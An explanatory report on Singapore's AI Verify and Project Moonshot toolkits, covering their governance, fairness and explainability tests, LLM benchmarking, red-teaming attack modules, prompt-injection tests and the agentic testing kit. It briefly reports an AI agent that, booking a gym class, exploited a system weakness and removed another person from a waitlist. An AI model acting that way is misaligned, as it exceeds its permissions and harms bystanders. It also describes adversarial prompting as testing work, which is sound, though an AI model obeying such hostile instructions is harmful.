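# Singapore's AI Verify and Project Moonshot as open testing toolkits for smaller states

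## What are AI Verify and Project Moonshot, and who builds them?

AI Verify and Project Moonshot are free, open-source toolkits for testing artificial intelligence systems. Both come from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government body that regulates and promotes the telecommunications, information technology and media industries. AI Verify dates from 2022 and mainly tests conventional machine-learning models, such as one a bank might use to score loan applicants. Project Moonshot followed in 2024 and tests large language models (LLMs), which learn from large amounts of text and produce text in reply to a prompt. It also tests the chatbots and other applications that companies build on LLMs. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, has run both projects and the community around them since June 2023.

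AI Verify consists of a testing framework and a software toolkit. The framework lists eleven governance principles, including transparency, fairness and accountability, along with the evidence that shows whether a system meets each one. The toolkit tests a model for fairness, robustness (whether the model copes with unexpected input) and explainability (which factors drove its output). It also records whether the company has the documents specified in the framework, and generates a report.

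Moonshot does two other jobs, benchmarking and red teaming. A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the answers. The AI Verify Foundation's *Frequently Asked Questions* compares it to an exam and gives a sample true-or-false item: nasi lemak is an Indian dish of coconut rice with braised chicken. The correct answer is "false", because the dish is Malay. Red teaming means deliberate attempts, by people or software, to make a system misbehave. All of this is part of AI assurance, which is testing and review meant to give people justified confidence in a system they did not build.

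### From written advice to software

Singapore began with a written guide, the Model AI Governance Framework, which is voluntary and meant for private companies that deploy AI. Lai, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *An Exploration of AI Evaluation Regimes in Singapore and Worldwide (Part 1)*, date its first edition to 23 January 2019 and its second to 21 January 2020. Under the framework, decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and human well-being should come first in a system's design. Its practical advice includes weighing how likely and how severe a harm is before deciding how closely a person must supervise the system. A self-assessment checklist and a collection of company examples came out with the second edition.

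A company could complete the checklist and still have little to show a sceptical customer. *Singapore's A.I.Verify builds trust through transparency*, a 2022 post on the OECD's AI policy site, gives this as the reason for moving beyond self-assessment and having companies back their claims in a way that others could check. Josephine Teo, then Minister for Communications and Information, announced AI Verify at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 25 May 2022. IMDA had developed it with the Personal Data Protection Commission, Singapore's privacy regulator.

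The 2022 version was a limited pilot. Companies had to register to get the software, which assessed eight of the eleven principles and left out security, data governance, and social and environmental well-being. Singapore's Ministry of Communications and Information reported in *Singapore launches worlds first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency* (2022) that ten organisations had already tried it or commented on it. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business AWS, as well as local companies such as DBS Bank and Singapore Airlines.

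The pilot became a public project in June 2023, when IMDA set up the AI Verify Foundation and released the code on GitHub, a site where developers share software. AAP's *Singapore launches AI Verify Foundation to shape the future* (2023) dates the foundation's launch to 7 June. The Apache 2.0 licence lets anyone use the software, alter it or build it into a commercial product.

By then ChatGPT had drawn attention to language models, which the AI Verify toolkit could not test. IMDA and the foundation responded in October 2023 with a catalogue of existing LLM tests and a "sandbox" in which companies could try out new ones together. IMDA gave its reasons in *Singapore's Approach to AI Governance*, a late 2023 slide deck published by ISO/IEC JTC 1, the information technology committee of the two main international standards bodies. Model developers and research labs had most of the expertise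 in evaluating language models, and few tests suited particular cultures or professions. In one sandbox project aimed at this shortage of tests, the American AI company Anthropic gave IMDA access to a model and a red-teaming platform, and IMDA supplied the cultural knowledge and carried out the attacks.

Moonshot came out of this work as an open beta on 31 May 2024. According to the launch release carried by AAP, its developers aimed for results that even a non-technical user could easily understand. In April 2025 the older toolkit, AI Verify, absorbed Veritas, a set of tests for financial institutions. That year IMDA also extended the testing framework, but not the toolkit's technical tests, to generative AI. In 2026 the foundation began to accredit outside testing firms under a scheme that the minister had announced on 18 May, according to EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that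 test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026).

### Why tools and guidance instead of a law

None of this is binding. In May 2024, Lai and colleagues described Singapore's regime for evaluating AI as entirely advisory. Singapore had chosen not to write a general AI statute like Europe's, but its Personal Data Protection Act applies when a company trains or runs an AI system on personal data. The privacy regulator issued guidelines in March 2024 on how the Act applies to these systems.

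The government explains its voluntary approach mostly as a matter of timing. In slides from 2023, IMDA described AI as a young and fast-moving field in which it was "premature to impose hard regulations", and proposed to support voluntary adoption for now. The framework used in the pilot had room for thresholds, the values that a system should reach on a given test, but IMDA left them blank because the technology, its uses and the test methods were all changing too quickly. A law that required companies to pass a test would have needed those thresholds.

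The Future of Privacy Forum's *AI Verify*, an analysis by an American think tank, adds two reasons. First, Singapore wants to be a global hub for developing and deploying AI, and its government worries that heavy rules would drive away investment. Second, the analysis argues that a small country is likely to be a "price-taker" in AI governance, meaning it has to accept terms that others set. Singapore therefore took principles already common to the EU, the OECD and others and built a way to test against them, rather than writing new ones.

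The price-taker argument is the one that matters most to other small states. It explains why Singapore borrowed its principles, but not why it has no statute, since a small country can also copy a large one's law. Explaining the lack of a statute also requires the other two reasons, the immature science and the fear of losing business. A government that gives those reasons less weight could accept the point about size and still legislate.

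Singapore's small size shows in its choice of a tool that works alongside several foreign regimes. While Singapore was developing AI Verify, the European Commission was drafting its AI Act, which would apply to companies outside Europe. Singaporean exporters would have to deal with those rules whatever their own parliament did. IMDA therefore set out to map its framework onto other governments' documents. It published a mapping to the risk management framework of NIST, the US standards agency, in 2023, and a second mapping for generative AI in 2025. In principle, a company can then gather its evidence once and use it in more than one market.

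IMDA also wanted the pilot to help companies earn the trust of customers and business partners by showing that their systems perform as claimed. Each company picks the benchmark it wants to meet, and AI Verify issues no pass or fail. IMDA also hoped to develop a local testing industry of developers, consultants and researchers. As companies tried the framework, it planned to collect the measures and practices they settled on, turn them into benchmarks for each industry and offer these to ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the international committee on AI standards. A country that cannot set the rules alone may still shape them by contributing worked-out methods. Singapore proposed a testing standard in 2026 that builds on the work behind both toolkits, according to Enterprise Singapore's *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*.

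The toolkit runs on the company's own machines, so models and data stay within the company. This makes companies more willing to agree to testing, but it also means that IMDA sees a result only if the company chooses to share it. The foundation asks users to volunteer case studies through a web form, with questions about why they chose AI Verify, what went wrong and what they changed afterwards. Companies that had a good experience are presumably the most likely to fill it in.

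### Who owns and steers the foundation

IMDA wholly owns the AI Verify Foundation, according to the foundation's *About the Foundation*. Companies and other organisations can join as premier or general members. Under the foundation's membership charter, each premier member appoints one representative to a Governing Committee, which gives guidance on strategy and sets the direction of the product roadmap. Only these representatives vote. Two-thirds of them make a quorum, decisions need a majority, and meetings are confidential unless the committee chooses otherwise.

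The foundation started with seven premier members. In 2024 they were Aicadium, Google, IBM, IMDA, Microsoft, Red Hat and Salesforce. By November 2026 there were nine. AWS, Dell and the testing firm Resaro had joined, and Aicadium, an AI company created by Singapore's state investor Temasek, had become a general member. IMDA thus holds one of the nine votes, and American technology companies hold seven, although Red Hat is a subsidiary of IBM. On paper, these companies could outvote the Singapore government on the roadmap for its own toolkits.

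The value of premier membership is doubtful. Under a footnote to the charter, neither class of member is legally a member of the company, so neither has the rights that Singapore's Companies Act gives company members. Their rights come from a contract with the foundation, and IMDA retains ownership. Premier membership looks more like a seat on a strong advisory board than a share in the enterprise, though a board with these members can still influence which tests get built.

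The funding is harder to trace because the charter mentions neither fees nor a budget, and leaves each side's obligations to separate membership agreements. As owner, IMDA presumably pays much of the cost, but its share is unknown. According to the foundation's FAQ on a later sandbox that pairs companies with outside testers, IMDA and the foundation charge nothing for introductions and were working towards paying part of the testers' fees. One condition of this subsidy would be testing in Singapore, so it would be less useful to companies elsewhere.

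General members are far more numerous. According to IMDA's slides, the foundation had more than 100 members in total on 1 November 2023, five months after the launch. Its home page gave no total in November 2026, but the number has very probably grown a good deal. In mid-2026, the AI Verify Foundation's *What our general members say*, a roughly alphabetical page of endorsements, listed about fifty organisations up to the Business Software Alliance. They include Adobe, Alibaba Cloud, the insurer AIA, Bosch, the accountants' body ACCA and an AI association from the Philippines. A fair number, such as BABL AI, Armilla and Bureau Veritas, sell audits or assurance and so have a commercial interest in testing becoming normal.

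### Who writes the code

Membership of the foundation is a poor guide to who writes the code, because members need not contribute any, and non-members may contribute as much as they like if they sign off their work under the same licence. Partners are another group. The launch release for Moonshot named DataRobot, an American AI software company, along with IBM, the telecoms group Singtel and Temasek, as organisations that had worked with the developers to make the tool useful to industry. The foundation's own list of design partners and contributors is different and longer, and includes the hospital group Thomson Medical, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and MLCommons, an industry consortium that makes benchmarks. Some of this help was probably advice or test material rather than code. DataRobot's clearest contribution was to build Moonshot's tests into its own product, as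 BigDATAwire (2024) reported on launch day.

Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, showed 308 stars (users' bookmarks) and 59 forks (copies made to work on) for Moonshot's main repository in early February 2026. The index also lists 1,159 commits, or saved changes, by 35 committers, but these two figures are undated and may be older. The work is fairly well spread, as the busiest committer made about 17 per cent of the changes. In early February 2026, some twenty months after its launch, the project was at version 0.7.6 and still in beta.

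These numbers are modest for a tool with so many well-known supporters. They are a poor measure of use, since a company can run Moonshot for years without starring it, but they are better evidence of who maintains it. In late 2024, Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / aiverify-foundation / moonshot issue stats* counted 250 proposed changes from 17 accounts. The developers had accepted 207 of them, usually within days, and with less than one comment for every three proposals. That looks like a small team working to a shared plan, since patches from strangers tend to need more discussion.

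Some of that team works for the government. Exceeds AI, a service that generates summaries of programmers' activity, profiles an account with the prefix "imda" whose owner was building data-upload and report-design features for Moonshot in January 2025. The owner of another "imda" account worked on the AI Verify toolkit for nine months, and someone with an "aivf" account edited the documentation of both. It is unknown how many of Moonshot's 35 committers come from outside IMDA, the foundation and their contractors, because GitHub accounts don't have to name an employer and a contractor's staff may well commit under their own names. Until someone publishes a breakdown, another government would be wise to assume that Moonshot's upkeep depends on IMDA's budget, however long the membership list is.

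## How do the toolkits test an AI system?

Both toolkits run a system on chosen inputs and report the results. AI Verify needs a trained model and a set of records that include the correct answers, while Moonshot needs a connection to a system that replies to text and a set of prompts to send it. AI Verify also has a long checklist that a person must fill in about how the company builds and manages the system.

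### From a principle to a report

The current framework document, *AI Verify Testing Framework For Traditional and Generative AI*, covers eleven principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human agency and oversight, and inclusive growth with societal and environmental well-being. "Traditional" AI here means models that classify or predict rather than generate text or images. For each principle, the document lists outcomes to aim for, a process for reaching each one, and the evidence that would show the company followed that process.

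Explainability, for example, involves both kinds of check. The framework defines it as the "ability to assess the factors that led to the AI system's decision", along with the system's overall behaviour and its consequences. The first outcome, or testable criterion, is that the developer runs explainability methods on each model so that users can understand what drives its output. The process is to analyse how much each input contributes to the output, and the metric is the values that a technical tool produces. AI Verify can calculate these values and chart them in its report.

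The second criterion is a preference for models that are easier to explain. Software cannot measure a preference, so the evidence is a document in which a company that picks a less explainable model records its reasons, the risks and the trade-offs. The user then marks the check "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and adds a comment if necessary. The answer goes into the report's summary.

According to the AI Verify Foundation's *AIVT 2.0 Features*, the toolkit has technical tests for only three of the eleven principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. The other eight have only process checks. For generative AI, the framework adds technical tests of safety, which the company would run with a tool such as Moonshot.

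Most of an assessment is therefore paperwork. The toolkit tracks 85 criteria across the eleven principles. The checklist on the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* page, which appears to be the generative AI version, has 106 checks. Seventeen concern safety and fifteen concern transparency, but only one concerns explainability, because the framework has no technical test for explaining a language model's output. Typical evidence includes a published privacy policy, a plan for telling users about incidents, and training records for staff who handle security.

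According to the AI Verify Foundation's *How It Works*, a user first designs the report by picking a template or assembling pages from ready-made charts. This choice determines which tests and process checks the user needs to complete. The user then supplies the model and data through a web portal, or runs the tests from a command line and uploads the results.

Version 2.0 of the toolkit accepts tables and images. The AI Verify Foundation's *Standalone model vs Model pipeline* describes three ways to connect a model. A company can upload the model file, if the model was built with a common software library such as scikit-learn or PyTorch. It can upload the model together with the code that prepares its data, the only option that works for images. Or it can let the toolkit query the model over an API, a standard connection between programs, without uploading it, but this works only for tables.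 In each case the toolkit treats the model as a black box, comparing its inputs with its outputs without examining how it works internally.

### Measuring a fairness gap

Suppose a bank tests a loan model on past applicants from two groups, with 100 creditworthy people in each. The model approves 90 of the creditworthy applicants in the first group and 72 in the second. The true positive rate is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model approves, so it is 0.90 for the first group and 0.72 for the second, a gap of 0.18.

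AI Verify can measure this gap, but the bank has to decide whether it is acceptable. Given the same figures, one bank might withdraw the model because it rejects 28 per cent of creditworthy applicants in the second group, compared with 10 per cent in the first. Another might set its limit for the gap at 0.20 and keep using the model.

The bank also chooses what to measure. If each group contains another 100 applicants who are not creditworthy, and the model wrongly approves 10 of them in each group, the false positive rate is 0.10 for both. A bank that had picked this metric would report no gap for the same model and the same people. AI Verify offers eight such rates for classification models, and a decision tree to help users choose among them. Under the framework, the company also names the sensitive features to compare, such as race, religion or gender, and where feasible consults the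 people affected about what fairness should mean.

AI Verify still sets no pass mark. Under the 2025 framework, the system's owner selects the fairness metric. For generative AI, people such as the product manager and the risk team decide whether the scores are good enough. The Veritas tests for financial institutions can apply a fairness threshold, but the user sets it. A sample command on PyPI, a public library of Python software, sets the threshold to 80 and also has fields for the metric and the groups. A government that wanted a minimum standard for lenders would have to choose the threshold, the metric and the groups itself.

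### How SHAP divides up a prediction

The fairness test shows whether a model treats two groups differently, but not why. To help find the reason, AI Verify includes SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which calculates how much each input contributed to a prediction. SHAP is based on Shapley values, a method from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players according to their contributions.

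In another invented case, a model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. With no information about the applicant, the model gives a baseline estimate of 0.30. The estimate is 0.50 with only the applicant's income, 0.40 with only the credit history, and 0.70 with both. Together, the two inputs raise the estimate by 0.40, and SHAP has to divide this increase between them.

The difficulty is that an input's contribution depends on when it arrives. Income adds 0.20 if it comes first, but 0.30 if the model already has the credit history. SHAP averages over the possible orders:

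| Order | Income adds | Credit history adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Credit history first | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Average | **0.25** | **0.15** |

The averages add up to 0.40, which accounts for the whole increase. Each on its own, the two inputs would have raised the estimate by 0.20 and 0.10, or 0.30 in total. The remaining 0.10 appears only when the model has both, and SHAP splits it equally between them. Three inputs have six possible orders to average over, and ten have more than 3.6 million, so software usually has to estimate the values.

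AI Verify has two other ways to show how an input affects predictions. A partial dependence plot varies one input, such as income, and shows how the average prediction changes. An accumulated local effects plot adds up the changes in prediction over many small steps in income. The second plot is often more reliable when inputs are correlated, as income and loan size tend to be, because it avoids averaging over unlikely combinations of them.

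The robustness test is simpler. AI Verify measures the model's accuracy on the original test data, then alters the data and measures the accuracy again. For images, the alteration might be a blur. For tables, the toolkit uses a boundary attack, an algorithm that searches for small changes to a record that change the model's answer. A large drop in accuracy is a warning sign, but here too the user decides how large a drop is acceptable.

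### Running a test in Moonshot

A chatbot's answer is rarely just "approve" or "reject", so it is harder to score than a loan decision. Moonshot therefore stores each test as a package of prompts and scoring rules. The user first links the system to Moonshot through a connector, a piece of code that passes prompts to a model and collects the replies. The AI Verify Foundation supplies connectors for popular providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and for these the user needs only an API key, the code that identifies a customer's account. A company with a chatbot on its own server has to write a short connector. This is usually worth doing, because testing the finished chatbot also tests the company's own instructions, documents and filters.

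Next, the user chooses a recipe, which contains at least one dataset of prompts and their correct or expected answers. It can also have a template that adds standard wording to each prompt, such as an instruction to reply only "true" or "false". A metric scores the replies, and a grading scale turns the score into a letter grade. In the nasi lemak question, the prompt is the claim about the dish, the expected answer is "false", and the metric could be the share of such questions that the model gets right. A cookbook is a set of recipes to run together. Users can also write their own recipes with their own data.

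The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* describes how to test whether an application discloses sensitive data. The user selects the application, enters the API key, picks the "Data Disclosure" cookbook, decides how many prompts to send and clicks "Run". Moonshot then gives an overall grade from A to E. The user can download a report with charts, or a file containing every prompt, every reply and how Moonshot scored it. The grades are useful for comparing two versions of an application, but the foundation tells users to judge for themselves what is acceptable.

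Moonshot can check a multiple-choice answer against the target, but a free-form reply has to be interpreted. The data disclosure test uses a second language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, to judge the replies, and the user has to supply an OpenAI key. So although Moonshot is free and runs on the user's own machine, this test sends the application's replies to OpenAI and will normally add to the user's OpenAI bill. A ministry testing a chatbot that handles citizens' records might not be able to accept that, in which case it would probably have to set up its own judge model.

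Benchmarks cover only the questions that somebody thought to include. For red teaming, the user opens a session, types prompts and reads the replies, and can send the same prompt to several systems at once. Moonshot also has attack modules, which generate hostile prompts automatically. According to Moonshot's description on Ecosyste.ms, some use a fixed algorithm and others use a language model to write the prompts. People are better at inventing new attacks, while the modules can repeat techniques from published research many more times than a person could.

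### The Starter Kit for LLM applications

Moonshot has a large library of tests but gives newcomers little guidance on which ones matter. IMDA addresses this with the Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines on which risks to test and how. A draft, open for consultation until 25 June 2025, covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts. The final version, IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), came out in January 2026. It adds bias in decision making as a fifth risk, widens hallucination to include inaccuracy, and renames data disclosure "data leakage". It draws on a pilot in which more than 30 companies took part in testing real applications, and on comments from more than 60 companies.

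A company using the kit first identifies the risks that apply to its application and sets a threshold for each, then runs the tests, and finally compares the results with the thresholds. IMDA recommends testing the application as a whole (output testing) and also testing its parts (component testing), especially when the results are poor. Suppose a chatbot tells an employee the wrong number of days' leave. An output test reveals the mistake, and a component test can show whether the chatbot retrieved the wrong page of the staff handbook or misread the right one.

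Moonshot implements much of the kit through four ready-made cookbooks, one for each risk in the 2025 draft. The table shows the five risks in the January version alongside the tests that the AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* listed in February 2026.

| Risk | What the output tests look for | Tests in Moonshot, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | Wrong or invented answers, inside and outside the application's subject | MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects (17,487 prompts); facts about Singapore (276) |
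| Bias in decision making | Different outcomes for different groups, or when only a personal attribute changes | None |
| Undesirable content | Harmful content, how easily a user can obtain it, and excessive caution | Twelve AILuminate sets from MLCommons (900); Singapore safety questions (59); Real Toxicity Prompts (198,884) |
| Data leakage | Release of sensitive data, how easily a user can obtain it, and excessive caution | AILuminate privacy set (100) |
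| Vulnerability to adversarial prompts | Obedience to hostile instructions, whether a user types them or they are hidden in material the application reads | CyberSecEval prompt injections (251) |

The cell is empty partly because Moonshot's cookbooks still followed the 2025 draft a month after IMDA had replaced it. The documentation also listed the third version of the CyberSecEval test, although IMDA's January kit had described the fourth as available in Moonshot. The web page may have been behind the software. Users should check which version of a test they are running before comparing scores with anyone else's.

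Bias would be hard to turn into a ready-made cookbook in any case. IMDA recommends two kinds of test for it. Parity testing compares outcomes across groups, much like the loan example above. Perturbation testing changes one attribute and keeps the rest the same, for instance by giving the same job application a man's name and then a woman's to see whether the recommendation changes. But IMDA offers no standard benchmark for bias, because the definition of fairness and the factors that should count depend on the use. It offers none for data leakage either, because the information that needs protecting differs between applications. Moonshot's privacy prompts are a general check and cannot show whether a hospital's chatbot leaks that hospital's records.

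Each organisation sets its own pass marks, with guidance from the kit. IMDA concluded that one baseline could not apply to every application, because a medical diagnosis tool has to be more accurate than a chatbot that answers customers' general questions.

A government in the Caribbean or the Pacific could run the cookbooks' general tests straight away, but it would have to write its own local questions. IMDA lists the AILuminate safety prompts as suited to a Western context. The two Singapore sets contain 335 questions in total, and in January 2026 IMDA was developing further tests of Singapore's facts, law and sensitivities. It also planned to add tests for the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in stages from that year.

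### Testing what an agent does

An AI agent can use tools, open files and carry out tasks for a user, so its final answer is a poor guide to what it did. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, reported that an agent in Australia, asked to book a gym class, found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the agent had made the booking could have missed this.

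IMDA released a second kit for such systems on 14 October 2026, the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. It is guidance rather than software, although Chee calls it a toolkit. It has four steps, according to AsiaOne's *No single safeguard is sufficient* (2026): identify the risks, design the tests, analyse the results and the agent's logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. The main addition is the logs, which let a tester check which tools the agent used, what information it looked at, what decisions it made and whether it stayed within its permissions. In the gym case, a complete log would have shown the agent changing a stranger's booking. The tester also checks that the safeguards work as intended.

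IMDA developed the kit with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and more than 20 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. It contains case studies on adapting the tests to different kinds of agents, and IMDA plans to revise it as practice improves.

Moonshot probably cannot run these tests yet. In February 2026, eight months before the new kit, its published features were benchmarks and prompt attacks for language models, with no tests for agents. The foundation may have added something since, but neither Chee nor AsiaOne reports any matching software. Moonshot's design is also a poor fit, because its recipes score replies to prompts. An agent test needs a safe copy of the booking system or database that the agent will act on, a record of each action and a list of what the agent may do. A developer could write a connector that gives an agent a task and scores its closing message,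 but this would not check the agent's actions. For now, an organisation that wants to follow the October kit will most likely have to build the test environment itself or pay a testing firm to do it.

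## Who uses the tools, and what do they offer a smaller state?

Few users are documented, and most are companies. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify users* page has stories from five companies that tried AI Verify: Dell, IBM, Singapore Airlines, the electric-vehicle charging business STRIDES Digital and the recruitment platform X0PA. IMDA's *About artificial intelligence (AI)* reports that the 2022 pilot attracted the interest of more than 50 companies. Interest could mean no more than signing up for the software, so this is weak evidence of use.

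Singapore Airlines tried AI Verify on Joey, a chatbot that answers employees' questions about human resources. According to the AI Verify Foundation's *From beta testing to success*, the early toolkit did not support the language model that Joey used to find and rank documents, so the airline relied on the written framework and its process checks. This took substantial time because staff had to learn how the framework was organised, set up a test environment and document their findings. The airline then added tests at several stages of development. It also added a visual aid to its model card, a short document describing a model, to show how explainable the model is. The published story gives no scores and mentions no fault in Joey.

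IBM tried the toolkit on a credit risk model, which was a better fit for it. The AI Verify Foundation's *IBM's Journey Towards Responsible AI Adoption with AI Verify* reproduces some of the charts but no findings about the model. IBM thought the tests of robustness, explainability and fairness needed more work and that outside contributors could help. Both accounts concern early versions of AI Verify. They show that the framework can change how a company works, but not that the software found a problem the company had missed.

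There is even less evidence about Moonshot. In July 2024, the AI Verify Foundation's page for Moonshot users had an endorsement from DataRobot but no test results.

### The Global AI Assurance Pilot

In February 2025, IMDA and the foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which matched 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore and the rest in eight other jurisdictions. Each application had to be live or intended for launch, and the testers had to examine the whole application, not only the model inside it. Twelve of the applications were for internal users and five for people outside the organisation.

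One application summarised medical reports at Changi General Hospital and recommended follow-up for each patient. Besides comparing the final recommendation with a doctor's, the testing firm SoftServe checked whether the application had extracted the right facts from the reports. It then ran those facts through the decision tree in the standard medical guideline to see what the recommendation should have been. These two extra tests used ordinary code rather than a language model to judge the results. They could also help show whether an error came from misreading a report or misapplying the guideline, which need different repairs.

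The firm Verify AI had less access and tested a road safety chatbot from its final answers alone. The AI Verify Foundation's *Verify AI* (2025) explains that this made it hard to trace the cause of a hallucination, because the testers could not see which passages the chatbot had retrieved.

The AI Verify Foundation's report on the pilot concluded that human experts were needed at every stage. They had to decide which risks mattered, choose the measures, label test data, check the automated judges and interpret the results. A doctor knows, for instance, that the wrong number of polyps can make an otherwise good colonoscopy summary useless, while a standard quality score may count it as one error among many. The report warned that organisations underestimate how much expert time testing takes.

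The most common difficulty was getting suitable test data, which 13 of the 17 pairs reported. The pairs rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks except for content safety, since no public set of questions covers a company's internal documents. Moonshot's ready-made tests are therefore of limited use for applications that rely on such documents, although users can load their own data.

Many of the projects took a total of 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks, and a few took hundreds of hours. Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases. With 300 cases, a fault that affects one reply in 1,000 has roughly a 74 per cent chance of never appearing. If each prompt is an independent trial, catching a one-in-10,000 failure with 99.99 per cent confidence takes about 92,000 prompts. Guardrails AI, one of the testing firms, suggested in the report that about 10,000 would be enough, but that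 many prompts give only a 63 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once.

The pilot is good evidence of how firms test applications, but it cannot show how safe the 17 applications were because IMDA and the foundation did not ask to see the test results. Ten testers used their own proprietary platforms, and the others used custom scripts and their existing test libraries. The report mentions Moonshot as a product that would benefit from the lessons but describes no test that ran on it, so the pilot is not evidence that the firms used Singapore's software.

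### From pilot to sandbox

The pilot became a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. According to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), a project can last up to three months and must teach IMDA and the foundation something new. Each project ends with a published case study or report. The sandbox does not provide a software environment for testing, and taking part does not bring regulatory approval.

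By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors and 12 geographies, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). The total probably includes the pilot's 17 projects, since the latest group had only 13. Changi General Hospital returned with a chatbot that helps junior doctors look up treatment guidelines and drug doses. The technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank had an internal chatbot tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters.

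The foundation credits the AI Verify testing framework and the Starter Kit with guiding these tests, but it doesn't say how many projects, if any, ran the AI Verify toolkit or Moonshot. A government that wants to know whether the free software is good enough for this work would do well to ask the testing firms, particularly those that already had their own platforms.

### The AI Playbook for Small States

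Singapore presents the toolkits to other governments through the Digital Forum of Small States (Digital FOSS), a group it convenes for small countries to discuss digital policy. Digital FOSS began in October 2022 as a branch of the Forum of Small States, which has 108 members. On 22 September 2024, IMDA and Rwanda's Ministry of ICT and Innovation published the *AI Playbook for Small States* for the group. The playbook acknowledges feedback and contributions from 24 countries, including Bhutan, Fiji, Zambia, Estonia and Switzerland.

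The playbook groups small states' difficulties under four headings: funding and other resources, small domestic markets, access to data, and a shortage of expertise. A small market makes it harder to spread costs and gives a country little say in how others develop AI. The playbook argues that testing can be expensive and difficult for businesses, and that open-source toolkits lower the cost and combine several methods in one product. It gives AI Verify and Moonshot as examples and lists an email address for questions.

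This is a reasonable case for sharing software, but it addresses only part of the problem the playbook describes. Free toolkits reduce the funding a country needs and spare it from hiring engineers to build its own. They do little about missing data, and the country still needs people who know what to test.

The playbook also describes the toolkits as tools for industry. It names no country other than Singapore that has adopted them, although it says Honduras, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia have used another shared tool, the United Nations Development Programme's (UNDP) fact-checking software iVerify. Rwanda's own example is a World Economic Forum framework that it adapted for medical chatbots. IMDA's *Responsible AI boosts consumer trust and business growth in Singapore* (2024) lists only one public agency among the AI Verify testers, Singapore's Land Transport Authority.

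None of these publications documents a government or regulator outside Singapore that runs, adapts or requires either toolkit. Some governments may use them without announcing it, since anyone can download the code. But Singapore would have good reason to publicise a foreign ministry that adopted its software, so the lack of an example by mid-2026, almost two years after the playbook, suggests that adoption is rare or nonexistent.

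Other governments have shown more interest in Singapore's testing exercises. In early 2025, IMDA reported that IndiaAI, the Indian government's AI programme, was looking to run its own version of the red teaming challenge described below. IndiaAI would be borrowing a method that is useful on its own and doesn't require any of Singapore's software.

### What a small state saves and what it must supply

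A government that adopted both toolkits would save most of the cost of developing them, but would still have to pay to run them.

| Need | What Singapore provides free | What the state must still supply |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Both toolkits, with a licence to alter them | Staff to install, connect and maintain them |
| Tests | Benchmarks, attack modules and the Starter Kits | Questions about local facts, law and customs, in local languages |
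| Computing | None | Machines, and fees for any commercial model used as the test subject or the judge |
| Reports | Templates, charts and a checklist | Pass marks, and people able to question the results |
| Authority | Voluntary guidance | A law, licence condition or contract that requires testing |

Labour is likely to be the largest of these costs. If a ministry had ten chatbots and each took as long to test as a typical application in the pilot, the work would take 500 to 1,000 hours, or about three to six months for one full-time employee. Some of those hours would have to come from doctors, tax officials or others who know the subject. The ministry would also need to test again after a major change. Infrastructure and model fees did not appear to be significant in the pilot, but few participants gave consistent figures and most of the tests were small.

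Singapore's tools don't give a government the authority to require a test, and many governments lack the institutions to use that authority. *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke et al., 2026) assessed 135 countries and jurisdictions using data up to September 2025, and found that only 28 had built independent oversight bodies for AI. It found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases where countries had active AI governance frameworks, and in 45 per cent of such cases in the Global South. In a foreword, Robert Opp, UNDP's chief digital officer, attributes low scores in developing countries partly to limited funding and technical evaluation capacity. A free toolkit could help with evaluation, but only if an office has the staff to run it.

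A state can require tests through its contracts without waiting for an AI law. UNDP's *Small States, Big Signals* (2026), which draws on work with eleven countries and territories, found that many of the most important decisions about AI governance are made in procurement offices and vendor contracts. A health ministry buying a chatbot could require the supplier to run specified Moonshot tests, add a set of local questions and hand over every prompt and reply. The supplier would do much of the work, but the ministry would still need someone who could tell whether the supplier had chosen easy questions. The ministry also couldn't use its contracts to require tests of AI systems that private companies sell to the public.

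### Why local-language testing matters

Test questions that reflect local language and culture are the hardest part of a toolkit to borrow. In November and December 2024, IMDA and the American non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a red teaming challenge on cultural bias in Asia-Pacific languages. For the first round, 54 experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology came to Singapore from nine countries. They tested four models, from Anthropic, Meta, Cohere and AI Singapore, in English and in a language of their own country. They prompted the models as ordinary users would, without showing malicious intent.

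The experts flagged 2,209 replies, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them as harmful. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 86.1 per cent of the successful attempts needed only one prompt. In one example, a model told a Malay speaker that older Malay women who did not wear a headscarf were a negative influence on teenagers. An online round with 308 participants from seven countries produced another 1,887 accepted examples.

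Regional languages accounted for 69.4 per cent of the successful attempts in the first round and English for 30.6 per cent. These are shares, not failure rates, so they do not mean that models failed more than twice as often in regional languages. IMDA acknowledged that participants' language skills affected the split, and different people tested each model with different prompts.

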